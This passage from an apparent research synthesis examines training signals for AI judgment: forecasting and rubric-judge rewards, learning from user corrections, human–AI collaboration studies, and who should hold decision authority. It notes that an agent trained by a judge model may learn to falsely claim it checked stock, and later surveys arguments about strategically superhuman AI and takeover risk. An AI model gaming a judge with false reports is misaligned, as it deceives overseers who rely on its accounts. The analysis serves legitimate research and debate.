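These agents plan only in a loose sense. They learn to predict the next screen during training, then act on what they learned without writing out a forecast before each action. Predicting the next screen is also very different from predicting whether a hospital will have a shortage in February.

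Rewards for forecasting world events teach something else again. They train a model to predict what happens while other people make the choices, and those choices carry information. Firms that hire rescue consultants fail more often than firms that don't, because firms hire them when they are already in trouble. In these invented figures for 1,000 firms, the consultants do some good:

| Firms | Number | Failures |
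|---|---|---|
| In trouble, hire consultants | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| In trouble, don't hire them | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Healthy, don't hire them | 800 | 40 (5%) |

Half of the firms with consultants fail, compared with 70 of the 850 firms without them, or about 8%. A forecaster who knows only whether a firm has hired consultants will get the best Brier score by predicting those rates. A planner that put the same rates into the formula above would never hire consultants, and a firm in trouble that followed its plan would fail 60% of the time instead of 50%. Statisticians write the quantity the forecaster estimates as P(failure | hires) and the one the planner needs as P(failure | do(hires)), where "do" means that someone makes the firm hire consultants regardless of its reasons.

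A better scoring rule can't fix this, because the forecasts are already correct for a bystander. Better evidence can help, since a forecaster who reads the firms' accounts can compare troubled firms with each other and find the ten-point benefit. But directors also act on information that isn't in the accounts, such as a private warning from the bank, and then the comparison misleads again. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem because their models try different actions from the same starting point. This requires an environment that researchers can reset, such as a simulated shop, and they can't reset a failing firm.

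Advisers have the same difficulty, since a director who asks about consultants needs to know the effect of hiring them. This may partly explain why models do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. But the problem is much easier to fix for agents, because they can practice huge numbers of actions in software, while nobody can repeat a firm's year with a different decision. Training on the effects of actions will therefore probably improve digital work first, which is the work that agents do.

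Planning also makes forecast errors matter more, because an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. If ten options are each worth 50 and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 65 on average, but the agent will get only 50. When the options differ in value, it may pass over a good one for a bad one it overestimated. Comparing more options makes this worse, so an agent that searches through hundreds of plans needs more reliable forecasts than a manager choosing between two suppliers.

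### Judge models as a source of reward

A model that can rank two plans for a manager can also do so thousands of times an hour for a training program. Its rankings then serve as a reward for training agents on this kind of work, where they have lacked one.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each task its own rubric. Each criterion has a weight w and a score c, which in the simplest case is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

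reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

A rubric for a saline order might give 0.5 for estimating the risk of a shortage from the supplier's record, 0.3 for checking the stock in the storeroom and 0.2 for comparing prices. A plan that omits only the stock check would score 0.7. An ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, matching the known answer, which has a weight of 1. Developers can therefore train on rubrics with the method they already use for code.

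The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists, because they can penalize a solution that reaches the right number through a spurious step.

Researchers have also used rubrics to train agents directly. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use criteria guided by experts in the field. A dense reward gives credit during the task instead of one score at the end. An agent that makes forty tool calls and then places a bad order learns little from a single score of zero. If it earns credit for checking the storeroom at the sixth call, training can preserve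 that step and change the others.

Small improvements in the judge can have large effects on this training. Suppose an agent writes one good plan and one bad one, and the judge picks the good one with probability a. Training then moves the agent toward the good plan with probability a and toward the bad one with probability 1 − a, so the average movement toward the good plan is proportional to 2a − 1. Raising a from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles that movement, because 2a − 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while a manager who let the same judge choose between the plans would be right only ten percentage points more often.

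That calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always prefers plans that name more suppliers, the agent will learn to name more suppliers. It may also learn to lie, because a judge that reads only the plan will give the full 1.0 to a plan that falsely says the agent checked the storeroom. To catch the lie, the judge needs a record of what the agent did and the ability to interpret it.

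Training agents with a judge model relies on judging being easier than doing, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to exploit this gap in work without automatic checks. The gap is wide for a travel itinerary, since anyone can see that a flight leaves before the train arrives. It is probably much narrower for a ten-year strategy, where recognizing a good plan takes most of the understanding needed to write one. A judge model is therefore least able to train agents in the kinds of judgment for which advisers most need a better signal.

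### Corrections from users

Ordinary use of an adviser produces training data too. When the manager rewrites a draft order, the software can save both versions, and the pair shows which one the manager preferred. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a complete system built on such pairs. Both authors work for Pheo, the company behind the system.

The AI starts by watching a professional work. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally it acts alone under monitoring. It moves through these stages separately for each skill, so it might order saline alone while still drafting letters for approval. Promotion requires four things:

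- people are correcting a smaller share of its outputs than they were three review periods earlier;
- that share is below a fixed threshold;
- a quality score is high enough, if a validated one exists;
- a person explicitly authorizes the promotion.

Demotion happens automatically if quality falls. The software first retrieves corrections as examples for similar tasks, without changing the model. Once enough corrections accumulate, developers can use them to train the model.

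If the manager reviews 50 orders in each of four periods and corrects 15, 12, 9 and then 4, the correction rate falls from 30% to 8%. With a threshold of 10%, the AI would qualify. But the rate would also be 8% if 20% of the orders were still wrong and the manager now read only 40% of them. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the manager catches only four of ten planted errors, the real error rate is probably closer to 8% ÷ 0.4 = 20%.

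The evidence is thin. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, a judge model scored outputs on six qualities, including how well they matched an expert's methods and style. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only look up the expert's material and 0.957 after it had turned that material into explicit guidance. The scores predate any human review and have no confidence intervals. The pilot didn't test whether an AI that had earned promotion could safely work alone.

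Corrections also have the same weakness as immediate approval, because an order that looked right in October but left a ward short in February counts as a success. How far the gains spread depends on who keeps the data. Weber and Taneja keep each customer's records separate, so a hospital's corrections would improve only its own agent. A provider that pooled corrections from every customer could improve all its agents at once.

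This route is awkward for supporters of augmentation because it depends on the arrangement they recommend. A person who reviews and improves an AI's work also produces a record that can be used to train AI to do the work without them, and more skilled reviewers produce better records.

### When judgment is the bottleneck

How much agents gain from any of these routes depends on what else they lack. In the simplest case, an agent succeeds only if it has the right plan and carries it out soundly:

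chance of success = chance of a right plan × chance of sound execution

The same improvement in planning is then worth three times as much to an agent that executes well:

| Chance of sound execution | Success if plans are right half the time | Success if plans are right 70% of the time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 45% | 63% | 18 points |

A person who follows the advice and carries out plans soundly 90% of the time also gains 18 points. So a signal for judgment helps people much more than agents while agents execute badly, but this advantage disappears once agents execute as well as people. Agents can still gain the missing 12 points later. If training raises execution from 0.3 to 0.9, an agent with the better plans gains 42 points, while one with the worse plans gains 30. A signal could therefore pass the early test in this example even though agents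 eventually get the full benefit.

The formula overstates the value of judgment where agents can check their own work. If an agent can try three independent plans and recognize failure, raising each plan's chance of being right from 50% to 70% raises the chance that at least one is right from 87.5% to 97.3%, a gain of about 10 points instead of 20. Agents can often use this kind of trial and error in programming, but not when ordering a winter's supply of saline.

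AI research is a good test of what limits agents, because it combines programming, which they do well, with decisions that nobody can check quickly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

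The agents proposed directions much like the original authors' but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They seem to have lacked a sense of what evidence would settle a question and when to start again.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This looks like the gap between judging and doing that rubric rewards exploit. Training on such reviews, which Kirgis and colleagues did not try, might therefore help where reading them did not.

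A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own scaffolding, produced nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and developers have released stronger models since. Some failures also had little to do with judgment, such as when the agents ignored explicit instructions about paper length and how often to seek reviews.

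Work outside AI research shows a similar pattern. In August, The Decoder reported on case studies in which coding agents modernized scientific software. In one, they made the main computing step 98.6 times faster. But the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence.

OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers are harder to interpret. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the agents' contribution as mainly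 implementation and experiments.

OpenAI's figures don't separate interventions in which people supplied judgment from those in which they supplied a missing password or a clearer instruction, so the figures don't show how much of the judgment came from people. The share of output is also a poor measure of planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. Researchers may keep doing the planning because they enjoy it or are accountable for it.

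OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

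Success rates by type of work suggest that agents lack more than judgment. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Better advice about what to build would help little with that kind of engineering. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a success rate of 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. Those environments contain the training signals, so agents are still poor at one of the jobs that would let them improve each other's judgment.

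The clearest sign of a human advantage in judgment is who came up with the ideas behind recent models. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers responsible for its initial training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers were judging their own contributions from memory, so they may have given too much credit to either people or Codex. Some said that agents still lacked "research taste", while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

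## Whether people use better advice or hand over the decision

A more accurate adviser doesn't automatically make people more accurate. The hospital manager who asks about saline still has to follow the good recommendations and reject the bad ones. If the manager ignores good advice, the better training makes no difference to the hospital, and if the manager accepts every recommendation, the hospital could save time by letting the software place the orders.

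### New information and double counting

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of an adviser into two parts:

benefit of assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for using it badly

The value of the new information is how much a perfect reasoner would gain by adding the AI's advice to what the person already knows. The penalty is how much worse the person does than that reasoner.

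A second source of information can be valuable even when neither source is much use alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients, using different evidence. One alarm means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two mean an 83% chance, which could justify treatment. If the AI instead read the same X-ray as the doctor, its agreement would add very little.

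Amin and colleagues use four terms for the possible results:

- *Augmentation:* the person does better with the AI than without it.
- *Impairment:* the person does worse with the AI than without it.
- *Complementarity:* the person with the AI does better than either does alone.
- *Automation:* the AI alone does best.

Whether people use better advice or hand over the decision depends on how good the AI is and on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Overlap matters because people tend to treat a second opinion as independent when it isn't, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose a manager and an AI have both read that a supplier's factory flooded. When the AI warns of a shortage, the manager counts the flood twice and orders too much.

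Amin and colleagues model this as estimating an unknown number. Let b be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone shares, h the precision of the person's own evidence and a the precision of the AI's, where higher precision means smaller errors. The average squared errors are:

person alone = 1/(b + h)

AI alone = 1/(b + a)

person with the AI = 1/(b + h + a) + 2 × overlap × a/(b + h + a)²

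The last term grows with overlap, because the AI then adds less information and the person double counts more of it. With b and h both set to 1, the errors work out like this:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, 25% overlap | Person with AI, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weaker than the person) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 (equal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
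| 1.1 (slightly stronger) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

At 90% overlap, the person does best alone while the AI is weaker, and the AI does best alone as soon as it is stronger. Decisions should therefore pass straight from the person to the AI, with no period when working together is best. With these numbers, the same is true at any overlap above 75%. At 25% overlap, the person should hand over only once the AI reaches a precision of about 2.6.

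Better models may not reduce the overlap between a model's evidence and a person's. Amin and colleagues show that if a model improves by drawing more evidence at random from the same sources, the proportion already familiar to the person stays the same. Policy analysts and language models draw on many of the same reports, so overlap could be high in the fields where people hope for better advice. A new source, such as a sensor in the storeroom, could change the proportion.

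A perfect reasoner would never do worse with the AI's advice, and so would never need to hand over the decision. In this model, automation outperforms advice only because people misuse the advice. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually do better if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But their model includes evidence that the AI can't reach, and if the person holds enough of it, the AI may never catch up. Nobody has yet measured how much people's evidence overlaps with the AI's across real fields, and they leave this to future work. They also analyze only one kind of mistake in detail.

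### The cost of a careless override

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI and human judgment, cites evidence that people also discount correct advice from an AI.

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time decides for themselves in a random 20% of cases and follows the AI in the rest. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the pair is right in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 70% = 74% of cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this rises to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

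The person would score 70% alone, so the better AI helps them a great deal and would count as a clear success under an uplift reward. But the person's involvement now lowers the score by five points instead of one, which gives their employer a stronger reason to remove them. An agent that acted on the AI's answers would also gain more from the improvement, 20 points compared with the pair's 16, because someone who ignores one recommendation in five gets only four-fifths of any improvement.

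The results change if the person can tell when the AI is wrong. This table assumes that they are still right 70% of the time in the cases they take over:

| How the person overrides | With an AI right 75% of the time | With an AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 95% |
| At random, in 20% of cases | 74% | 90% |
| Half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones | 81.5% | 93.9% |
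| All of its wrong answers and none of its right ones | 92.5% | 98.5% |

The person in the third row has some insight into when the AI is wrong, since they are five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. They add 6.5 points to the weaker AI's score but subtract about one point from the stronger AI's. To raise the score, a person has to be about 1.3 times as likely to override wrong answers as right ones with the weaker AI, and more than eight times as likely with the stronger one. As AI advisers improve, people need to be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones just to avoid lowering the score, and they see fewer mistakes to learn from.

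Many forecasters may already be in this position, now that an AI has won a Metaculus Cup. The standard for relying on AI can also be low. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) points out that decision-makers often have no randomized trial to consult, so an AI's forecast only has to be better than a human's.

### Evidence from people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

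When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI with it.

Experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI had different results on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People would get that combined score if they replaced the AI's answers with their own at random in 22% of cases. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Choosing at random between the AI's answers and their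 own would have given people a score between 73% and 81%, so they must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong.

The same three researchers have since automated the analysis and restricted it to generative AI. The October 2026 run of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Modern chatbots therefore haven't solved the problem, at least in the published experiments.

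In 2024, neither explanations nor dividing the work between people and AI had a significant effect, though only three experiments had assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In the update's newer studies, both were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from others in many ways.

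There are also reasons to be cautious about the main result. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses also compare the combination with whichever partner proved stronger in the results. An organization has to choose before it has results, and if it chose the weaker partner, it might do worse than the combination.

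*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on this question in forecasting. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some had a GPT-4-Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

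The good assistant reduced people's errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the biased one reduced them by 28%, even though its own forecasts were very inaccurate. Its figure for migrants was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. People may have benefited from talking the questions through, or from having any number to start from. Excluding one question about Bitcoin that distorted the comparison, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. The experiment doesn't show that people could tell good advice from bad.

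A newer pilot suggests that averages can hide very different ways of using an adviser. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had small teams discuss Polymarket questions, after which each member entered a forecast. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
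| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than those without it. But the nine who reasoned with the AI beat every model and nearly matched the market. They also scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives.

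These results are fragile. Ming sorted the participants into groups afterwards, so the successful nine may simply have been better forecasters who also had a different style. Teammates also discussed the questions, so the nine are not fully independent cases.

Ming also tried a model that responded with questions instead of answers. A larger share of people reasoned with it (30% instead of 21%), but those who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10, so a company would have little reason to sell such an adviser.

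Averaging human and AI predictions may not help either. In the venture tournament described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, combining the best expert's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model alone. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the tournament did not test how well the expert and the model might have done in conversation.

### Why people defer when they know better

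The usual explanation for overreliance, which means following advice when one's own judgment would be better, is that people trust AI too much. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that it can also be rational. Thinking takes effort, so a person who wants the best return will accept the AI's answer whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − cost of effort/(reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

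Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working the answer out takes effort worth 1 penny. Avoiding that effort is then worth losing up to one-sixth, or about 17 percentage points, in accuracy. Someone who would be right 85% of the time should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time, even if they know both figures. If a right answer earned 60 pence, avoiding the effort would be worth losing less than two points.

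Holstein and colleagues tested whether different payments would change this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves:

| Payment | AI's answer accepted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people are better than the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for a right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
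| 3p for a right answer, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p for a right answer, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The flat bonus mostly encouraged people to game the system by choosing to solve an image themselves and then submitting the AI's answer anyway. They did this at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% under the ordinary payment. The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to images where the AI was likely to be wrong. But it also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on images where the AI was better.

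The fall in acceptance was large, but the evidence for better decisions is weaker. Overall accuracy rose by one point, about a tenth of a standard deviation. That would normally be far too small to detect with 60 people per group, so its reported significance probably depends on how the researchers weighted the data. The targeted group also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images completed suggests they got about 15 images right, compared with 16 for the group given the ordinary payment.

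A targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Training that improves calibration could therefore help people decide where to focus their effort. It would also help an agent decide when to ask a person.

### Who should hold the authority

Organizations often decide for people whether an AI will advise them or replace them. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) analyzes such choices by separating prediction from judgment. Prediction means estimating what is true or will happen, and judgment, in the paper's narrow sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each situation.

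They give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. If refusing an honest payment costs £20 in lost goodwill and approving a fraudulent one costs £180, the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud is above 10%, because at 10% the expected cost of either choice is £18. Somebody has to work out the two costs to find that threshold. But if an AI could identify every fraud with certainty, the bank would refuse those payments and approve the rest whatever the costs were, so better prediction would replace judgment.

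In other cases, better prediction makes judgment more valuable. A forecast that 5,000 more elderly people will live near a hospital isn't enough to decide whether to open a new ward. Somebody still has to work out what the ward would be worth with and without those extra patients. Agrawal and colleagues show that prediction and judgment are substitutes when people already expect an action to be good in one situation and bad in another, and complements when people have no such expectation. A better forecasting signal could therefore remove people from decisions like the bank's while making them more useful in decisions like the hospital's.

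The argument assumes that only people can judge, because no AI could work out what a person values. That assumption was easier to accept in 2017 than it is now. The Habermas Machine already predicts how members of a group will rank statements, and rewarding models for good advice trains them to work out more of what people value.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision either to an AI, whose choices match the employer's interests more closely, or to an employee, who has to make an effort to learn what the options are worth. The employee has less reason to make that effort if the AI is likely to decide anyway. An employer who wants the effort is therefore more likely to give the employee authority, and may also invest less in making the AI reliable or adopt an AI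 that may be biased.

Suppose the manager who orders a hospital's saline chooses the right order 60% of the time without checking the storeroom records and 85% of the time after studying them for an hour. An AI is right 80% of the time. The hospital should leave the decision to the manager if having that authority would motivate the manager to spend the hour, and otherwise give it to the AI. If better training raises the AI's accuracy to 90%, the hospital should let the AI decide whether or not the manager would study the records, unless the manager can improve on the AI's advice.

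Handing over decisions also makes it harder to measure how much people have gained. Suppose the manager makes 100 decisions with an AI's help and gets 74 right. After the AI improves, the hospital gives it 60 of those decisions, and the manager gets 36 of the remaining 40 right. The accuracy of assisted decisions has risen from 74% to 90%, but the manager now makes fewer than half as many. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss that the AI now makes most of the decisions.

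### Reasons to keep the decision

Some errors are much worse than others, so average accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone on simple, low-risk tasks and adding human oversight as mistakes become more harmful. It argues that people may be worth involving in high-risk work even where the AI is better on average, because they can prevent rare but severe errors. For example, a hospital reviewer who stops one fatal medical order in a hundred but introduces mistakes into five routine ones lowers overall accuracy and is still worth having. The reviewer must recognize the fatal order, though, and the paper cites studies in which faulty AI misled even medical specialists.

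Accountability is another reason for people to keep the decision. If a ward runs out of saline, patients can expect somebody to explain the decision and face the consequences. In Holstein's formula, a larger penalty for being wrong makes independent thought more worthwhile, so accountability can reduce overreliance on the AI. It can also increase it, because a manager who expects more blame for overriding the AI than for following it will follow it. The manager will then be accountable for decisions the AI in effect made.

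People also know things that the AI doesn't. The saline manager remembered that the storeroom was half full, and evidence like this keeps overlap low. But a hospital can give the AI its stock records, so this advantage may not last. It also doesn't appear in every setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on forecasting retail demand, in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the time horizon was short.

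People have a lasting reason to stay involved in some tasks because they value things that better predictions can't provide. Afroogh and colleagues mention parents who would rather read a bedtime story themselves, and patients who want a doctor's or nurse's support even when an AI could diagnose them just as well.

Applying other values takes less human involvement than it seems to. The hospital's board could decide once how much risk of a shortage it will accept, then let an agent place every order within that limit. People would still choose the goal but hand over the individual decisions. This works only if the board can state what it wants in advance, and the board may not realize that the children's ward should come first until there is a shortage.

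## Whether better judgment makes agents more dangerous or safer

A hospital board that lets an agent order its saline wants the agent to judge well, because a careless one could leave a ward without supplies. Poor forecasting wouldn't make the agent safer. Better judgment becomes dangerous when an agent's goals conflict with people's, or when a company uses capable agents to rush into something reckless. In both cases the most worrying part of judgment is strategy, the ability to work out how to reach distant goals when other people have their own plans.

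### Strategy as the dangerous skill

A forum writer known as benwr argues that people should watch for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action, the work of chief executives, military officers and statesmen. On this view, AI agents don't threaten humanity's survival until they reach roughly human level at strategy, but they are likely to soon after. From then on, either agents must have goals compatible with human interests, or people must measure and limit, more and more accurately, what agents can do.

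The definition of strategic power covers results as well as reasoning. A skilled planner confined to a simulation has no strategic power because it can't affect anything outside. Besides planning ability, an agent needs money, access and people who will act for it. Training with a forecasting reward doesn't provide any of these, but an agent that controls a hospital's purchasing account already has some of them.

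The threshold also moves as people improve. A commenter pointed out that if AI helps people with strategy, the best human groups become harder to beat, so people might stay ahead indefinitely. benwr agreed that this was possible but didn't count on it, because agents could use most of the same aids. The exceptions would be improvements to people themselves, such as brain-computer implants. This is a serious problem for augmentation through software, because most of what raises the quality of assisted decisions, H, would eventually also raise what agents achieve alone, G, and people would stay ahead only until agents caught up.

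Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for decision analysis, is less worried. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, he expects "AI intellectuals", systems that can do high-level strategic analysis, to improve gradually and change the world slowly. Many organizations succeed because they have a monopoly or get a long list of details right, so a 20% better strategy might raise a firm's profits by only 0.5%. When leaders make bad decisions, the cause is often stubbornness or a conflict of interest, and somebody had already recommended the right course.

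In the discussion that followed, Gooen guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year, which would compound to a 63% gain over ten years. He offered all these figures as illustrations, without data.

Gooen also notes that forecasting organizations have struggled to influence decisions and that popular commentators do well without being accurate. These are good reasons to expect modest gains from advisers, but they apply much less to an agent, which can act on its own estimates without persuading a committee. If Gooen is right about how little people listen to accurate forecasts, better strategic judgment could favor agents.

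Gooen thinks a system twice as good as the best human intellectuals could be safer to take advice from than they are, but a system a hundred times as good might not be, especially if it arrived quickly. He would build the first system and use it to help decide what to do next. A commenter feared that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI needed before it could take over the world, and suggested building more passive systems that check claims to knowledge.

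Research on business strategy gives some support to the idea of gradual change. The journal essay *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) predicts that AI will enter strategic work where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. But a training signal for judgment also measures performance, so a developer who finds a good way to score strategic advice may also give companies the evidence they want before letting an agent set strategy.

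An AI may have influence without that permission. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) models AI and human strategists and finds that the AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. Gans assumes that AI does best where data are plentiful and has trouble earning trust where a decision depends on judgment. With plenty of data on a supplier's deliveries, an AI might therefore greatly influence a hospital's orders even if a manager still signs each one.

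### How much foresight is worth

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that superior strategy would let AI dominate people. They compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. People will have AI to help them, whereas most arguments about losing control imagine AI competing with unaided people.

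Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because engineers can test the design on its merits. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy confidently until the company has carried it out. Their "short-term AI" includes systems that drive cars or make trades, so it would also cover the hospital's ordering agent. The systems they worry about are therefore a much smaller group than agents in general.

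Their main argument is that processing more information helps less the further ahead one predicts. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks further out. As a made-up example using Brier scores, where lower is better, an advanced system might score 0.05 on events next week while a rule of thumb scores 0.20. For events in ten years, they might score 0.24 and 0.25.

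A small advantage can still matter to an agent that acts often. If it makes 10,000 independent £1 bets at even odds, with a 51% chance of winning each, it can expect to gain £200 and has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. With a single bet, its chance is 51%. Similarly, a small advantage would help an agent negotiating thousands of contracts more reliably than a country choosing a defense policy.

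An agent also doesn't have to see ten years ahead, because it can look a month ahead, act, see what happened and look again. Barak and Edelman make a good case against elaborate plans with many branches, which they compare to three-dimensional chess, but their case is weaker against an agent that plans a short way ahead and revises its plans faster than its competitors do.

Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Those who later ran firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.6 for mayors and 1.2 for doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

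Critics replied that people differ very little compared with the full range of possible minds, so luck and personality could determine who becomes a leader even if a far better planner would beat them all. In the discussion, the essay's defenders conceded that they couldn't rule this out, but saw no evidence for it. Gooen's essay gives another reason to doubt the Swedish comparison. He says most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, so companies probably chose them for other skills. If so, their test scores are weak evidence of what strategic skill is worth.

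A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Their arguments are about what usually happens, and they present their conclusion as likely rather than proven.

They also argue that long-term strategy is hard to train. Suppose a model receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability d of leading to a dead end:

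chance of reaching a reward = (1 − d)ᴴ

If d is 10%, the model reaches a reward 35% of the time after ten steps but only 0.5% of the time after fifty, so it has very little to learn from on long tasks.

This argument is partly out of date. The essay dates from the time of GPT-3 and describes reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Reinforcement learning has since worked well in mathematics and programming, and rubrics can give credit partway through a task. Better training signals for judgment would reduce the obstacle further but not remove it, because nobody can rerun a decade to see how a different strategy would have turned out.

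### AI systems that advise a pause

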